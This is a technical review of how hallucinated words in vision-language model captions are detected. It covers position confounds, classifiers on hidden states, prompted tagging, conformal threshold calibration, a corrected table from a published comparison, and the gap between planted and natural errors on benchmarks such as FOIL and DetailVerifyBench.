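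A program produced the labels. A language model listed the objects in each caption, and three object detectors looked for them in the image. If the detectors didn't find an object, the program marked the whole sentence that mentioned it as wrong, then removed the mark from any phrase naming an object they had found. The results therefore show how well the classifier finds doubtful passages, but not whether it can pick out the exact word.

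| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State without the image (h₂) | 66.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| State with the image (h₁) | 68.9% | 63.5% | 66.1% |
| Difference (h₁ − h₂) | 77.3% | 66.9% | 71.7% |

The difference worked best, as Sun and colleagues had expected. But the classifier did nearly as well without any information from the picture as it did with the ordinary state. About 27% of the tokens were labelled wrong, so flagging every token would give an F1 of only 42%. Sun and colleagues think the classifier without the image probably learned where in a caption errors tend to occur.

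### How much is just position?

Captioners make more mistakes towards the end of a long description, so a detector can use a word's position to help find errors without using the image. Captioners tend to mention large, obvious objects first and smaller ones later, and as the text grows they may infer objects from what they have already written.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, measured how well a word's position alone predicts whether it is wrong. They used captions by six vision-language models for 5,000 MS-COCO images, and scored each object word by the number of tokens before it, divided by the length of the caption. This score had an average AUROC of 80.5%. SVAR, which measures attention to the image, averaged 81.3%, the best of seven methods based on the captioner's internal signals. On captions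 by the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, position did better than all seven methods.

A method's scores could match an object's position in the caption by coincidence, so Chen and colleagues altered the captions. They recalculated an object's score after removing the sentences before it, and again after replacing those sentences with uninformative text that kept the object in roughly the same place. Comparing the two results separates the effect of position from the effect of what the earlier sentences said. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, position explained about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 67% of the fall in GLSim's. When they replaced the picture with a blank grey image, SVAR detected errors almost as well as before.

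These results cast doubt on MetaToken's ranking of its statistics. Fieback and colleagues ranked the number of mentions first, attention to the image second, and relative position last. But the third-ranked statistic adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens so far, so it falls steadily through the caption and is partly a measure of position. Attention to the image also changes with position. Relative position may have ranked last because the classifier already had the same information from other statistics.

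A trained classifier can still outperform word position alone. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position and the scores of all seven methods. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.51 for position alone to 0.71. Most of the gain came from methods that compare words with image patches and from the captioner's confidence, which is a weak signal by itself. SVAR and another attention-based method contributed nothing.

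Two token-level detectors from April 2026 use these signals differently, though both check only object words. *HaloProbe* (2026) separates position and repetition from the captioner's attention and confidence, then uses both groups to estimate the probability of an error. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) measures how widely a token's attention is spread over the image and whether the token matches any particular patch.

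### Asking a general model to tag the caption

A general vision-language model can mark wrong words without training for the task. The user gives it the image and the caption, and asks it to copy the caption with tags around the wrong words. A program then removes the tags and records where they were. In the cyclists caption, the wrong word is "dog", so the opening tag should come after 51 characters and the closing tag after 54.

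*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* prompts the model to return the text character for character, without correcting typos or spacing and without adding an explanation. The model must tag the smallest piece of text that contains the error, and add an error type and the grade for likely agreement.

Exact copying matters because the program locates words by counting characters. If the model left out "down" while copying the cyclists caption, everything after it would move five characters to the left, and the mark meant for "dog" would fall on the end of "approaching". A program can correct this by matching the copy against the original before transferring the marks.

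Another option is to ask a model for a list of wrong phrases and search for them in the caption. According to Vázquez and colleagues, one competition entry had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the spans and used rules to align them with the text. A list is ambiguous if the caption contains the same word twice, and the search fails if the model paraphrases. Token classifiers avoid these problems because they score the caption's existing tokens.

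Over-long spans are harder to repair, because a tag around "approaching a dog" is valid even if only "dog" is wrong. The Vroom-Vroom team left spans of more than 100 characters out of its training examples. It also combined the marks of five models and kept only the characters that at least two flagged. If one model marks "a dog" and two others mark "dog", the word "a" has only one vote and is removed. The team calculated each character's probability by adding the confidences of the models that flagged it and dividing by five. With confidences of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, each character in "dog" would get 0.4.

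Sometimes a program can't read the answer, for example because a closing tag is missing. The SHROOM-Visions organisers gave participants a format checker to catch such mistakes before submission. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* doesn't report how often its models altered the text or broke the format. An evaluator can ask the model again, discard the faulty tag or treat the answer as having no flags. The last option can reward an unreadable answer, since the competition gave full marks for flagging nothing in an error-free item.

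The Vroom-Vroom team trained four of its five models to write tags and gave the fifth, a version of Gemma-4, six labelled examples in the prompt instead. On held-out data in four languages, the prompted model's average overlap with the key was 41.7%, compared with 42.6% for a trained Gemma-4 and 44.9% for the committee of five. A classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL reached 41.6%. The team chose its two-vote rule on the same data, which slightly favours the committee.

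*SpanCalib-VLM* (2026) reports that tag-writing models tend to be overconfident, and that token classifiers give better probabilities but mark spans too cautiously. It therefore takes candidate spans from a tag-writing model and adjusts their probabilities with a token classifier.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Labels | Access to the captioner | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' model | About 16,000 training examples marked by people | None | One run of a fairly small model |
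| HalLocalizer, text and image | About 125,000 training examples, mostly with planted errors | None | One run of a small encoder |
| MetaToken | Automatic labels for about 4,000 captions per captioner and dataset | Attention and token probabilities | About 0.07 seconds per image |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | Automatic labels for captions of 2,000 images | Hidden states | An extra run of the captioner without the image |
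| Tagging by prompt | None, or a few examples | None | A large model must write out the whole caption |

Tagging takes more compute as captions get longer and more models are used. *SpanCalib-VLM* reports times of up to 23 seconds per item for a model that reasons before it answers. A committee of five needs five large models, whereas a classifier on hidden states needs only one run of one model.

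### Do the labels carry over to another captioner?

Park and colleagues describe HalLocalizer as a plug-and-play module for existing vision-language models. However, the scores above come from HalLoc's own test set, where the errors were planted in the same way as in the training data. These scores don't measure how well HalLocalizer detects the errors of a new captioner.

Fieback and colleagues say that MetaToken can be applied to any open captioner, meaning that you can train a new classifier for each one. They didn't test whether a classifier trained on LLaVA's captions works on InstructBLIP's. Sun and colleagues say that their classifier needs retraining for other models. The numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning across models, so weights learned for one captioner can't be directly reused for another.

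Liang and colleagues tested their model on images from Muse, a generator that had supplied none of the training images. The model's quality scores and maps of faulty regions helped improve Muse's images, but the tests didn't measure whether it marked the right words.

The SHROOM-Visions competition comes closer to testing detectors on a new author. Its training data came from five vision-language models, and its test data added texts that people had written with deliberate errors. Vázquez and colleagues ranked the competing systems separately on randomly sampled model outputs and on the human texts. When systems were ranked by span overlap, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the language. Systems that did better on one part of the test therefore mostly did better on the other, though in English and Chinese the scores differed systematically between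 the parts. The competition didn't test detectors on outputs from a model that was absent from training. Training on more captioners might help, and Wada and colleagues collected human labels for the outputs of twelve.

Even changing the prompt for the same captioner can make a detector much less accurate. Chen and colleagues asked the larger LLaVA-1.5 model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which moved many hallucinated objects towards the start of the caption. On these captions, SVAR did little better than chance. MetaToken's classifiers rely on similar attention signals, and Fieback and colleagues trained and tested them on captions written for a single prompt, "Describe all objects in the image."

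## How is the balance set between flagging correct words and missing errors?

With a looser threshold, a detector catches more errors but also flags more correct words. CLIP4DM flags a word if its score is below a threshold. In 2024, Nam and colleagues tested its larger version on Rich-HF with two thresholds. At −0.00005, precision was 48.7% and recall was 23.1%. At the looser threshold of −0.00001, precision fell to 36.5% and recall rose to 51.6%.

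To make these results easier to compare, the table converts them to word counts for a text of 1,000 words, 200 of which are wrong. About 20% of the words in the Rich-HF test set are wrong, since 74% of the prompts contain errors, those prompts have 3.5 wrong words on average, and the average prompt is 12.8 words long. The table also includes the multi-head model that Liang and colleagues trained on Rich-HF.

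| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong words flagged | Correct words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4DM, stricter threshold | 48.7% | 23.1% | 31.4% | 46 | 49 |
| CLIP4DM, looser threshold | 36.5% | 51.6% | 42.7% | 103 | 180 |
| Trained multi-head model | 62.9% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 66 | 39 |

Loosening CLIP4DM's threshold catches 57 more errors but adds 131 false alarms. Only 30% of the new flags are right, compared with 49% at the stricter threshold.

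CLIP4DM caught only 7.6% of wrong numbers. This was almost certainly measured at the stricter threshold, because recall was below 34% for every part of speech that Nam and colleagues listed. The looser threshold would probably catch more wrong numbers but also flag more correct words.

### Similar F1, different behaviour

The trained model and CLIP4DM with the looser threshold have almost the same F1, 43.3% and 42.7%, but they would suit different people. CLIP4DM flags 283 of the 1,000 words, mostly false alarms. The trained model flags 105 words, most of them correctly, but misses two-thirds of the errors.

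CLIP4DM catches 37 more errors than the trained model but raises 141 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is at least 3.8 times as bad as flagging a correct word. That may be true if an editor checks every flag before publication, but it is unlikely if a program deletes the flagged words automatically.

If a detector gave each word a true probability p of being wrong, the costs would determine the threshold directly. Suppose a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving a word unflagged then has an expected cost of pk, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

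p > 1 / (1 + k).

The threshold would be 50% if missing an error were as bad as flagging a correct word, and about 21% if it were 3.8 times as bad. CLIP4DM's scores are not probabilities, so its users have to choose a threshold by testing several on captions with known errors.

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, which builds in a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. Loosening the threshold raises F1 from pooled counts as long as the share of new flags that mark real errors is more than half the current F1. At the stricter threshold, CLIP4DM's F1 was 31.4%, so new flags would raise it if more than 15.7% of them marked real errors. 30% did, and F1 rose by 11 points even though most of the new flags were false alarms. At an F1 of 40%, adding flags can still raise the score when nearly four in five are false.

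Flagging every word would give an F1 of 33% here, slightly higher than CLIP4DM's at the stricter threshold, though few readers would prefer to have every word flagged.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

Another way to choose a threshold is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then catch as many errors as possible within that limit. In 2025, Gomes and colleagues did this with a method called conformal risk control. They applied it to their word-hiding detector, which gives a word a higher error score if hiding it makes the caption fit the image better. The procedure has four steps:

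1. Choose a tolerated rate of false alarms, such as 20%, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Run the detector on a calibration set, which is a sample of captions with known errors, and measure the false-alarm rate at each possible threshold.
3. Add a safety margin to each measured rate, because the rate in the sample may be lower than the true rate.
4. Take the loosest threshold for which the rate plus the margin is within the tolerance, provided that every stricter threshold also passes.

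Suppose the tolerance is 20% and the margin is 2.6 percentage points. Three thresholds, from strict to loose, have measured rates of 15%, 17% and 19%. With the margin added, these become 17.6%, 19.6% and 21.6%. The procedure chooses the second threshold. The evidence isn't strong enough to show that the third threshold's true rate is below 20%, even though its measured rate is.

The size of the margin depends mainly on the number of calibration captions, n. A simple version of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives a margin of

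√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, or 5% for a confidence level of 95%. This comes to 4.0 percentage points for 955 captions and 0.6 points for 39,530, which are the sizes of the two calibration sets that Gomes and colleagues used.

They obtained smaller margins by combining two sharper bounds. Both limit the probability that a sample would show a rate of t or lower if the true rate were R. The sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality puts this probability at no more than

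exp(−n[t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R))]).

The Bentkus inequality compares the sample with n tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability R. Its limit is e (about 2.72) times the probability of getting at most nt heads, with nt rounded up to a whole number. Gomes and colleagues use whichever limit is lower. The measured rate plus its margin is the largest R for which that limit is at least δ, since at any higher true rate the probability of a sample rate this low would be below δ.

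The published figures suggest that the confidence level was probably 95%. On FOIL, with a tolerance of 20%, the chosen threshold had a measured rate of 19.58%. The Bentkus inequality gives exactly this figure for 39,530 captions at 95% confidence, and the results for the other tolerances fit equally well.

### Why limit false alarms?

Gomes and colleagues limit false alarms to prevent over-detection, in which a detector catches the errors by flagging most of the caption. A limit on missed errors would not prevent this, since a detector that flags every word misses nothing. However, a detector could meet the limit on false alarms by flagging nothing. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the limit avoids this, because the detector then flags as many words as the limit allows.

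On FOIL, where a faulty caption has one wrong word, the limit is set on the false discovery rate, the share of flagged words that are correct. On Rich-HF, where a prompt may have several wrong words, the limit is set on the false positive rate, the share of correct words that the detector flags.

A stricter threshold can't raise the false positive rate, because it only removes flags, but it can raise or lower the false discovery rate. Suppose a detector flags "dog", which is wrong, and "road", which is correct, in the caption about cyclists approaching a pigeon, and gives "road" the higher error score. Half of its flags are false. If a stricter threshold removes "dog", the only remaining flag is false, and the false discovery rate rises to 100%. This is why every stricter threshold must also pass.

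### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average rate over all captions from the same source as the calibration set, not to each caption separately. A detector with an average false positive rate of 20% could therefore flag every correct word in some captions and none in others. If you repeated the calibration many times with new samples, at least 95% of the thresholds you chose would have a true average rate within the tolerance.

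The guarantee does not limit missed errors either. A poor detector can have the same guarantee as a good one, but it will need a stricter threshold and will catch fewer errors. The guarantee also depends on the answer key. If the key for "A man rides a horse" marks only "rides" as wrong, flagging "horse" counts as a false alarm.

The guarantee still holds with a small calibration set, but the threshold is stricter than necessary. With 955 prompts from Rich-HF and a tolerance of 20%, the measured false positive rate at the chosen threshold was only 17.4%. The gap would be much wider with 100 prompts. At a tolerance of 10%, a threshold would pass only if its measured rate was about 3.5% or lower, so the detector would miss many errors it could have caught within the limit.

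Differences between the calibration captions and the new ones are more serious, because the mathematics assumes that both come from the same source. Gomes and colleagues expect the guarantee to hold under slight differences but not severe ones. Caption length matters in particular. The greater risk comes from setting a threshold on short captions, because it tends to be too loose for long ones and can push false alarms above the limit. Even the validation and test sets of Rich-HF differ noticeably in how many words per prompt the detector can hide.

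The procedure needs only a score for each word, so it could also set thresholds for CLIP4DM or a trained detector. Other papers apply conformal methods to units other than single words. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) treats each detail in a generated text as a hypothesis and tests whether it is true. *CEBC* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal control to reduce hallucinations during generation, with an existing detector and no additional training.

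### Results on FOIL

Gomes and colleagues tried nine tolerances on FOIL, from 10% to 50%. The table shows three for the smaller of their two CLIP models. Location accuracy here is the top-word form, and the top word must also pass the threshold. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Tolerated false discovery rate | Rate on the test set | Location accuracy | Average precision for captions | Share of all flags that were false |
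|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 33.7% | 60.8% | At least 37% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 40.2% | 59.7% | At least 49% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 48.8% | 54.7% | At least 65% |

The gains from loosening the limit shrink quickly. The first five points of extra tolerance raised location accuracy by 3.7 points, while the last five raised it by 0.9.

The last column may be surprising because Gomes and colleagues define the false discovery rate they control as an average over captions, so a rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of all flags are false. A caption without flags must count as 0%, or a very strict threshold could not have a low rate. These captions therefore pull the average down.

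At the 20% tolerance, at least about half of the detector's flags on FOIL captions were false. In a typical group of 100 captions, 50 are faulty, and the detector flagged the wrong word in 41.9% of those, which gives about 21 correct flags. The false discovery rates of the 100 captions average 20.2%, so as fractions they add up to 20.2. Each caption with a false alarm adds at most 1 to this sum and the others add nothing, so there must be at least 20 false alarms. Someone who wants four out of five flags to be right therefore can't rely on this setting.

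On the test set, the average rate was above the tolerance at all nine settings, but by at most 0.27 percentage points, which is too small to matter in practice. Gomes and colleagues describe the observed rates as consistently below the tolerance, but this is true only of the calibration set. The excess may come from differences between the two sets of captions, since FOIL's test captions use different word swaps from its training captions.

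The threshold carried over well to nocaps-FOIL, which covers a wider range of objects than FOIL. The threshold set on FOIL for a tolerance of 20% gave a false discovery rate on nocaps-FOIL of 18.6% for the smaller model and 19.1% for the larger one. The similar caption lengths may have helped, as captions average 10.7 words in FOIL and 11.5 in nocaps-FOIL.

### Results on Rich-HF

Rich-HF is harder to calibrate for. Its test prompts range from 1 to 182 words, and its calibration set is about one-fortieth the size of FOIL's. The table shows results for the smaller model at five of the nine tolerances.

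| Tolerated false positive rate | Rate on the calibration set | Rate on the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 for words | F1 for whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 39.3% | 27.4% | 53.0% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 30.4% | 50.5% | 38.0% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 31.4% | 31.2% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.8% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 69.4% | 43.6% | 65.3% |
| 50% | 46.7% | 48.6% | 31.8% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 62.4% |

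The highest F1 for words, 44.8%, came with a false positive rate of 48.6%. In an average prompt, with about ten correct words and two or three wrong ones, the detector would flag about five of the correct words. A user would have to check more than half of the prompt.

F1 rose because the detector caught more errors, but it had become poor at distinguishing wrong words from correct ones. As the tolerance went from 20% to 50%, recall rose by 25.5 percentage points and the false positive rate by 31.7, so the detector flagged a larger additional share of the correct words than of the wrong ones. The new flags were little or no more likely to be right than flags placed at random on words in the prompts. Extra flags raise F1 when the share of them that are right is more than half the current F1. If about 20% of the words are errors, even random flags can therefore raise an F1 that is below 40%.

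Precision stays between 30% and 32% from the 20% tolerance onwards, but this may not mean that the extra flags were harmless. Gomes and colleagues probably averaged precision over prompts and scored it as 0 where the detector flagged nothing. Loosening the threshold then replaces some of these zeros with positive values, which can hide a fall in precision on other prompts. Each F1 in the table has the same problem, because it is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall given beside it.

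The false positive rate on the test set was above the limit at four of the nine tolerances (30%, 35%, 40% and 45%). The largest excess was at 35%, where the rate was 31.9% on the calibration set and 36.8% on the test set. That difference of about five points is larger than the safety margin of about three. It is also larger than chance would usually produce between two samples of this size, so it probably reflects the differences between the two sets of prompts.

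Gomes and colleagues choose the tolerance with the best F1 on the calibration set. On FOIL, where they explain this rule, they calculate F1 for whole captions, and it peaks at a tolerance of 20%. The calibration scores on Rich-HF also peak at 20%, but F1 for words on the Rich-HF test set was still rising at 50%. The rule therefore avoids the worst over-detection, partly because it isn't designed to maximise F1 for words.

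### An error in a published comparison

Gomes and colleagues compare their detector with earlier ones on Rich-HF and conclude that it has a higher F1 than the trained multi-head model. Their table gives the trained model a precision of 43.3%, a recall of 62.9% and an F1 of 33.0%, which is lower than both. For ALOHa and both versions of CLIP4DM, the F1 in the table is well above the midpoint between precision and recall.

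The explanation is a copying mistake. Nam and colleagues list the scores in the order F1, precision, recall. Gomes and colleagues kept the numbers for the earlier methods in that order but put them under the headings precision, recall and F1. The original results from Liang and colleagues confirm this. The next table puts the numbers under the right headings.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
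|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHa | 31.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| CLIP4DM, smaller CLIP | 32.8% | 50.4% | 39.8% |
| CLIP4DM, larger CLIP | 36.5% | 51.6% | 42.7% |
| Trained model, multi-head | 62.9% | 33.0% | 43.3% |
| Trained model, augmented prompt | 61.3% | 34.1% | 43.9% |
| Hiding words, smaller CLIP | 31.2% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Hiding words, larger CLIP | 32.0% | 64.2% | 42.7% |

The new detector therefore doesn't beat the trained model on F1, as claimed, because its scores of 41.7% and 42.7% are lower than the trained model's 43.3% and 43.9%. It does still beat ALOHa. The mistake also led Gomes and colleagues to say that the new detector's F1 is lower than CLIP4DM's, when it is higher with the smaller CLIP model and equal with the larger one.

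The claim of much higher recall than CLIP4DM also holds, but the advantage is about 12 points, not the 28 to 30 suggested by the published, uncorrected table. The recall advantage over the trained model is far larger than it appeared in that table, which put both at about 63%, when the trained model actually found only a third of the wrong words.

The mistake remained when the paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. Gomes and colleagues kept the same headings and repeated the claim about F1. The association's online record of the paper listed no correction as of April 2026.

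The comparison may also be too favourable to the smaller model, because its figures are for a tolerance of 30%, although 20% did best on the calibration set. Of the nine tolerances, 30% gave the best F1 for whole prompts on the test set. This may be a coincidence, but choosing the tolerance by its test results would bias the comparison. At 20%, the smaller model's F1 for words was 38.0%, below the 39.8% of CLIP4DM's smaller version.

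Most of the new detector's advantage in recall over CLIP4DM seems to come from its looser threshold. At a tolerance of 20%, the smaller model had a recall of 50.5% and a precision of 30.4%, close to the 50.4% and 32.8% of CLIP4DM's smaller version. Even this comparison is approximate, because Liang and colleagues counted tokens, Nam and colleagues counted words, and Gomes and colleagues probably averaged over prompts. Differences of one or two points in this table therefore don't show which detector is better.

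## Do detectors that find planted errors also find real ones?

In 2024, the larger version of the detector CLIP4DM found the wrong word in 83.6% of the faulty captions in FOIL, where researchers planted the errors, but in only 34.8% of those in HAT. Captioning models made HAT's errors while describing photographs, and people marked them afterwards. The other detectors Nam and colleagues compared also did worse on HAT.

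| Location accuracy in 2024, % | FOIL (planted) | nocaps-FOIL (planted) | HAT (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.0 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
| ALOHa | 40.0 | 45.2 | 20.3 |
| CLIP4DM, smaller CLIP | 73.2 | 60.3 | 19.3 |
| CLIP4DM, larger CLIP | 83.6 | 71.6 | 34.8 |

HAT's captions are nearly as short as FOIL's, so length doesn't explain the drop. HAT should be a little easier in one respect, because a caption may name several hallucinated objects and a detector succeeds if it identifies any of them. Only about 135 of HAT's captions contain an error, so the 34.8% could be off by about eight points by chance, but that is too little to explain a 49-point drop.

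The detectors' ranking also changes. The smaller CLIP4DM beats ALOHa by 33 points on FOIL, but ALOHa leads by about one caption on HAT.

### Errors that the text gives away

A planted error can be easy to detect because it reads oddly. If someone changes "a fork beside the plate" to "a snowboard beside the plate", a reader can suspect "snowboard" without seeing the picture. The procedure for planting errors may also insert some words much more often than people write them. Even if each caption reads well enough, a classifier trained on thousands of them can learn that those words are likely to be wrong.

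FOIL has the subtler problem, which is that its planted errors can often be detected from the text alone. *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions* (2018) reports that a small neural network, given only a caption's words and not their order, classified FOIL captions as correct or wrong with 89.3% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. HieCoAtt, the best classifier in the original study, had reached only 64.1% with the picture.

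The Sheffield researchers then measured which word most influenced the classifier's decision. In 96.6% of cases it was the foil. For example, the classifier rejected the caption "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes" because of "ball", the planted word. A program could therefore locate FOIL's errors very well without using the images.

Adding a standard set of image features to the text-only classifier lowered its accuracy slightly, to 88.4%. A list of the objects in the picture raised accuracy to 95.1% when an object detector supplied the list and to about 96% when it came from the MS-COCO labels. Both figures are higher than the 92.9% that people achieved, but the FOIL procedure also used the MS-COCO labels to choose its foils.

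It is unclear why the original study missed this bias. Its text-only model scored 55.6%, while a similar model built by the Sheffield researchers scored 85.1%. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias in correspondence and said they were working on a fix. The Sheffield researchers found no such bias in companion datasets with swapped verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

The bias matters mainly for detectors trained on FOIL. CLIP4DM and ALOHa were not trained on its captions, although a few of CLIP4DM's settings were chosen using them. Both had little opportunity to learn which words are suspicious in FOIL, so their lower scores on HAT must have some other cause.

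Wang and colleagues tried to plant errors for DetailVerifyBench that couldn't be detected from the text alone. They started with captions that Gemini-3-Pro had written and people had corrected. Gemini-3-Flash inserted plausible errors of ten kinds, such as wrong numbers, colours and camera angles. GPT-5.2 then checked each caption for errors without the image. Wang and colleagues discarded every error it caught and told Gemini-3-Flash what had given the error away before the next attempt.

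In tests with the image available, models had more trouble finding the errors that survived filtering. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.63 before any filtering to 0.48 after one round and 0.43 after two, and a third round made no difference. Some of this drop is expected because the filter removes the errors that GPT-5.2 detects easily. But the F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not used for filtering, fell almost as much, from 0.57 to 0.39, so many of the discarded errors must have been easy for other models too.

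This filter might miss a bias like FOIL's. GPT-5.2 was not trained on the planted errors, so it could only flag captions that seemed odd on their own. Ruling out a learnable pattern would require training a text-only classifier on many of the planted captions and confirming that it does no better than chance on the rest.

### Natural and planted errors in the same captions

DetailVerifyBench allows an unusually direct comparison because its natural and planted errors are in captions of the same images by the same captioner. Its 1,000 captions average just over 200 words and contain 1,724 natural errors, or one per 117 words. By the counts on Wang and colleagues' project page, 3,249 words (1.6%) are wrong. The models had to copy each caption and put tags around the wrong words. The table shows some of the results from April 2026.

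| F1 for tokens | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Seed2.0-pro | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

No model scored above 0.13 on natural errors. The planted errors were much easier for nearly every model, even though they had passed the text-only filter. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, finding only 7% of the wrong tokens in either version.

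The gap doesn't arise because the planted set contains easier types of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was lower on natural errors within every type that the two sets share:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall, April 2026 | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Colour | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Position | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Number | 0.59 | 0.17 |

Nor can the number of planted errors per caption explain these differences, because recall doesn't depend on the base rate.

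### How much of the gap comes from averaging?

Based on Wang and colleagues' error rates, 374 of the 1,000 captions contain no natural error. The F1 scores appear to be averages over captions, so they depend on how Wang and colleagues scored these 374, which they don't explain.

The scoring almost certainly didn't give full marks for leaving a correct caption unflagged. Under that rule, a program that flagged nothing would score 0.37, nearly three times the best model's score. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 0.01 and found about 1% of the wrong tokens. To score that low under that rule, it would have had to flag something in nearly every correct caption.

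If correct captions always count as zero, even a perfect detector would score only 0.63 on natural errors. Seed2.0-pro's results give some evidence that they are counted this way. Its overall recall on natural errors was 0.12, lower than its recall on seven of the eight error types. It is hard to get such a low overall figure unless something else, such as many zeros, pulls it down. On planted errors, its overall recall of 0.68 was well within the range for the separate types. This isn't proof, because averaging over captions weights errors differently from averaging over errors.

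If the average F1 on natural errors counts correct captions as zeros, dividing it by 0.626, the share of captions with errors, removes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 then rises from 0.12 to 0.19, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 0.13 to 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on planted errors, so the treatment of correct captions explains at most 0.07 of the 0.54 gap between its scores on planted and natural errors.

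GPT-5.2's F1 of 0.05 was among the lowest. By the same arithmetic, flagging every word would give about 0.03 if correct captions count as zero, or 0.05 if they are left out.

Disagreement about which words are wrong must lower the scores on natural errors too, because the answer key is based on one annotator's corrections. Annotators may also have missed some errors, and a detector that found those would have lost points. But these problems would have to be very severe to lower a good detector's score to 0.2. In the study of video captions described earlier, one annotator's marks would have scored roughly 0.6 against another's.

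### Stronger captioners make subtler errors

All the natural errors in DetailVerifyBench come from one captioner, Gemini-3-Pro. HalDec-Bench covers many captioners, and its results suggest that Gemini-3-Pro's errors are especially hard to detect. Saito and colleagues showed each detector an image and a single sentence, and asked it to rate how well the two matched from 0 to 100. They calculated each detector's AUROC, and also ran four of the detectors on older tests.

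| AUROC in March 2026, % | FOIL | HAT | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.6 | 84.6 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 91.8 | 76.6 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama-4, 109B | 90.3 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 89.6 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 66.1 |

All four detectors score well on FOIL, but none scores above 70% on GPT-4o's captions. Large differences between them also don't show up on FOIL. Gemma-3 beat Llama-4 by 1.5 points on FOIL but trailed it by 13 on captions from ShareGPT, an open captioner from 2023. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same benchmark, had already reported that models which did well on its captions also did well on older tests, but that the reverse did not always hold.

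Errors were harder to detect in captions from better captioners. ShareGPT made an error in 26.6% of its sentences and GPT-5 in 6.5%. Gemini-3-Pro, the best detector on average, had an AUROC of 85.2% on ShareGPT's captions and 75.8% on GPT-5's. On the captions that Gemini-3-Pro wrote, no detector scored above 62.2%, and most were within a few points of the 50% expected by chance. Those captions had only about 190 wrong sentences, so each of these figures could be off by four or five points. Still, the results make DetailVerifyBench's low scores less surprising, and suggest that detectors would do better on the natural errors of a weaker captioner.

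We would expect this pattern if captioners and detectors have difficulty with the same things. A strong captioner names the large, clear objects correctly, so its remaining errors concern details it could not recognise. A detector with similar visual ability will have difficulty with those details too. Planted errors are not selected for difficulty in this way. FOIL's rules instead favour easy cases, because they restrict swaps to prominent objects, which are usually easy to see.

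### Other reasons why detectors miss natural errors

Some detectors are unusually poor at judging their own captions. In Saito and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 performed about equally well on average, with AUROCs of 65.9% and 66.5%. On GPT-4o's captions, however, Qwen-2.5 scored 66.1% and GPT-4o only 58.2%. GPT-4o also rated its own wrong sentences higher than Llama-4's. A model that mistook a shadow for a cat when writing a caption may well make the same mistake when checking it.

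This doesn't happen with every model, since GPT-5 had the second-highest AUROC of all the detectors on its own captions. But it is a reason to check captions with a different model from the one that wrote them. The same effect might also have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score in DetailVerifyBench, where it had made all the natural errors itself, though several other companies' models did no better.

Natural errors also tend to be plausible as language. Saito and colleagues used the largest Llama-4 to calculate how probable each sentence was when paired with a random image, to limit the image's influence. The model assigned higher probabilities to the wrong sentences than to the correct ones. In FOIL, by contrast, the words alone were enough to identify most of the false captions. A detector that relied on how natural a sentence sounds would do well on FOIL but tend to accept the errors in HalDec-Bench.

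The caption from DetailVerifyBench that wrongly lists a Safari icon shows how this can happen. Safari is normally in the dock of a Mac, so a captioner may add it even when it's absent, and most of the models that checked the caption failed to flag it. But Llama-4 was still good at detecting ShareGPT's errors, so it must have used the image as well as plausibility.

Detectors gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct. Saito and colleagues gave the detectors one sentence at a time, without its position in the caption, so the detectors could not have used position directly. Opening sentences usually describe the scene in general terms, and the detectors seem to score that style of sentence higher. This is partly reasonable, because all the captioners made fewer mistakes in the first sentence than in the next few, but it makes the detectors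 more likely to miss errors in opening sentences.

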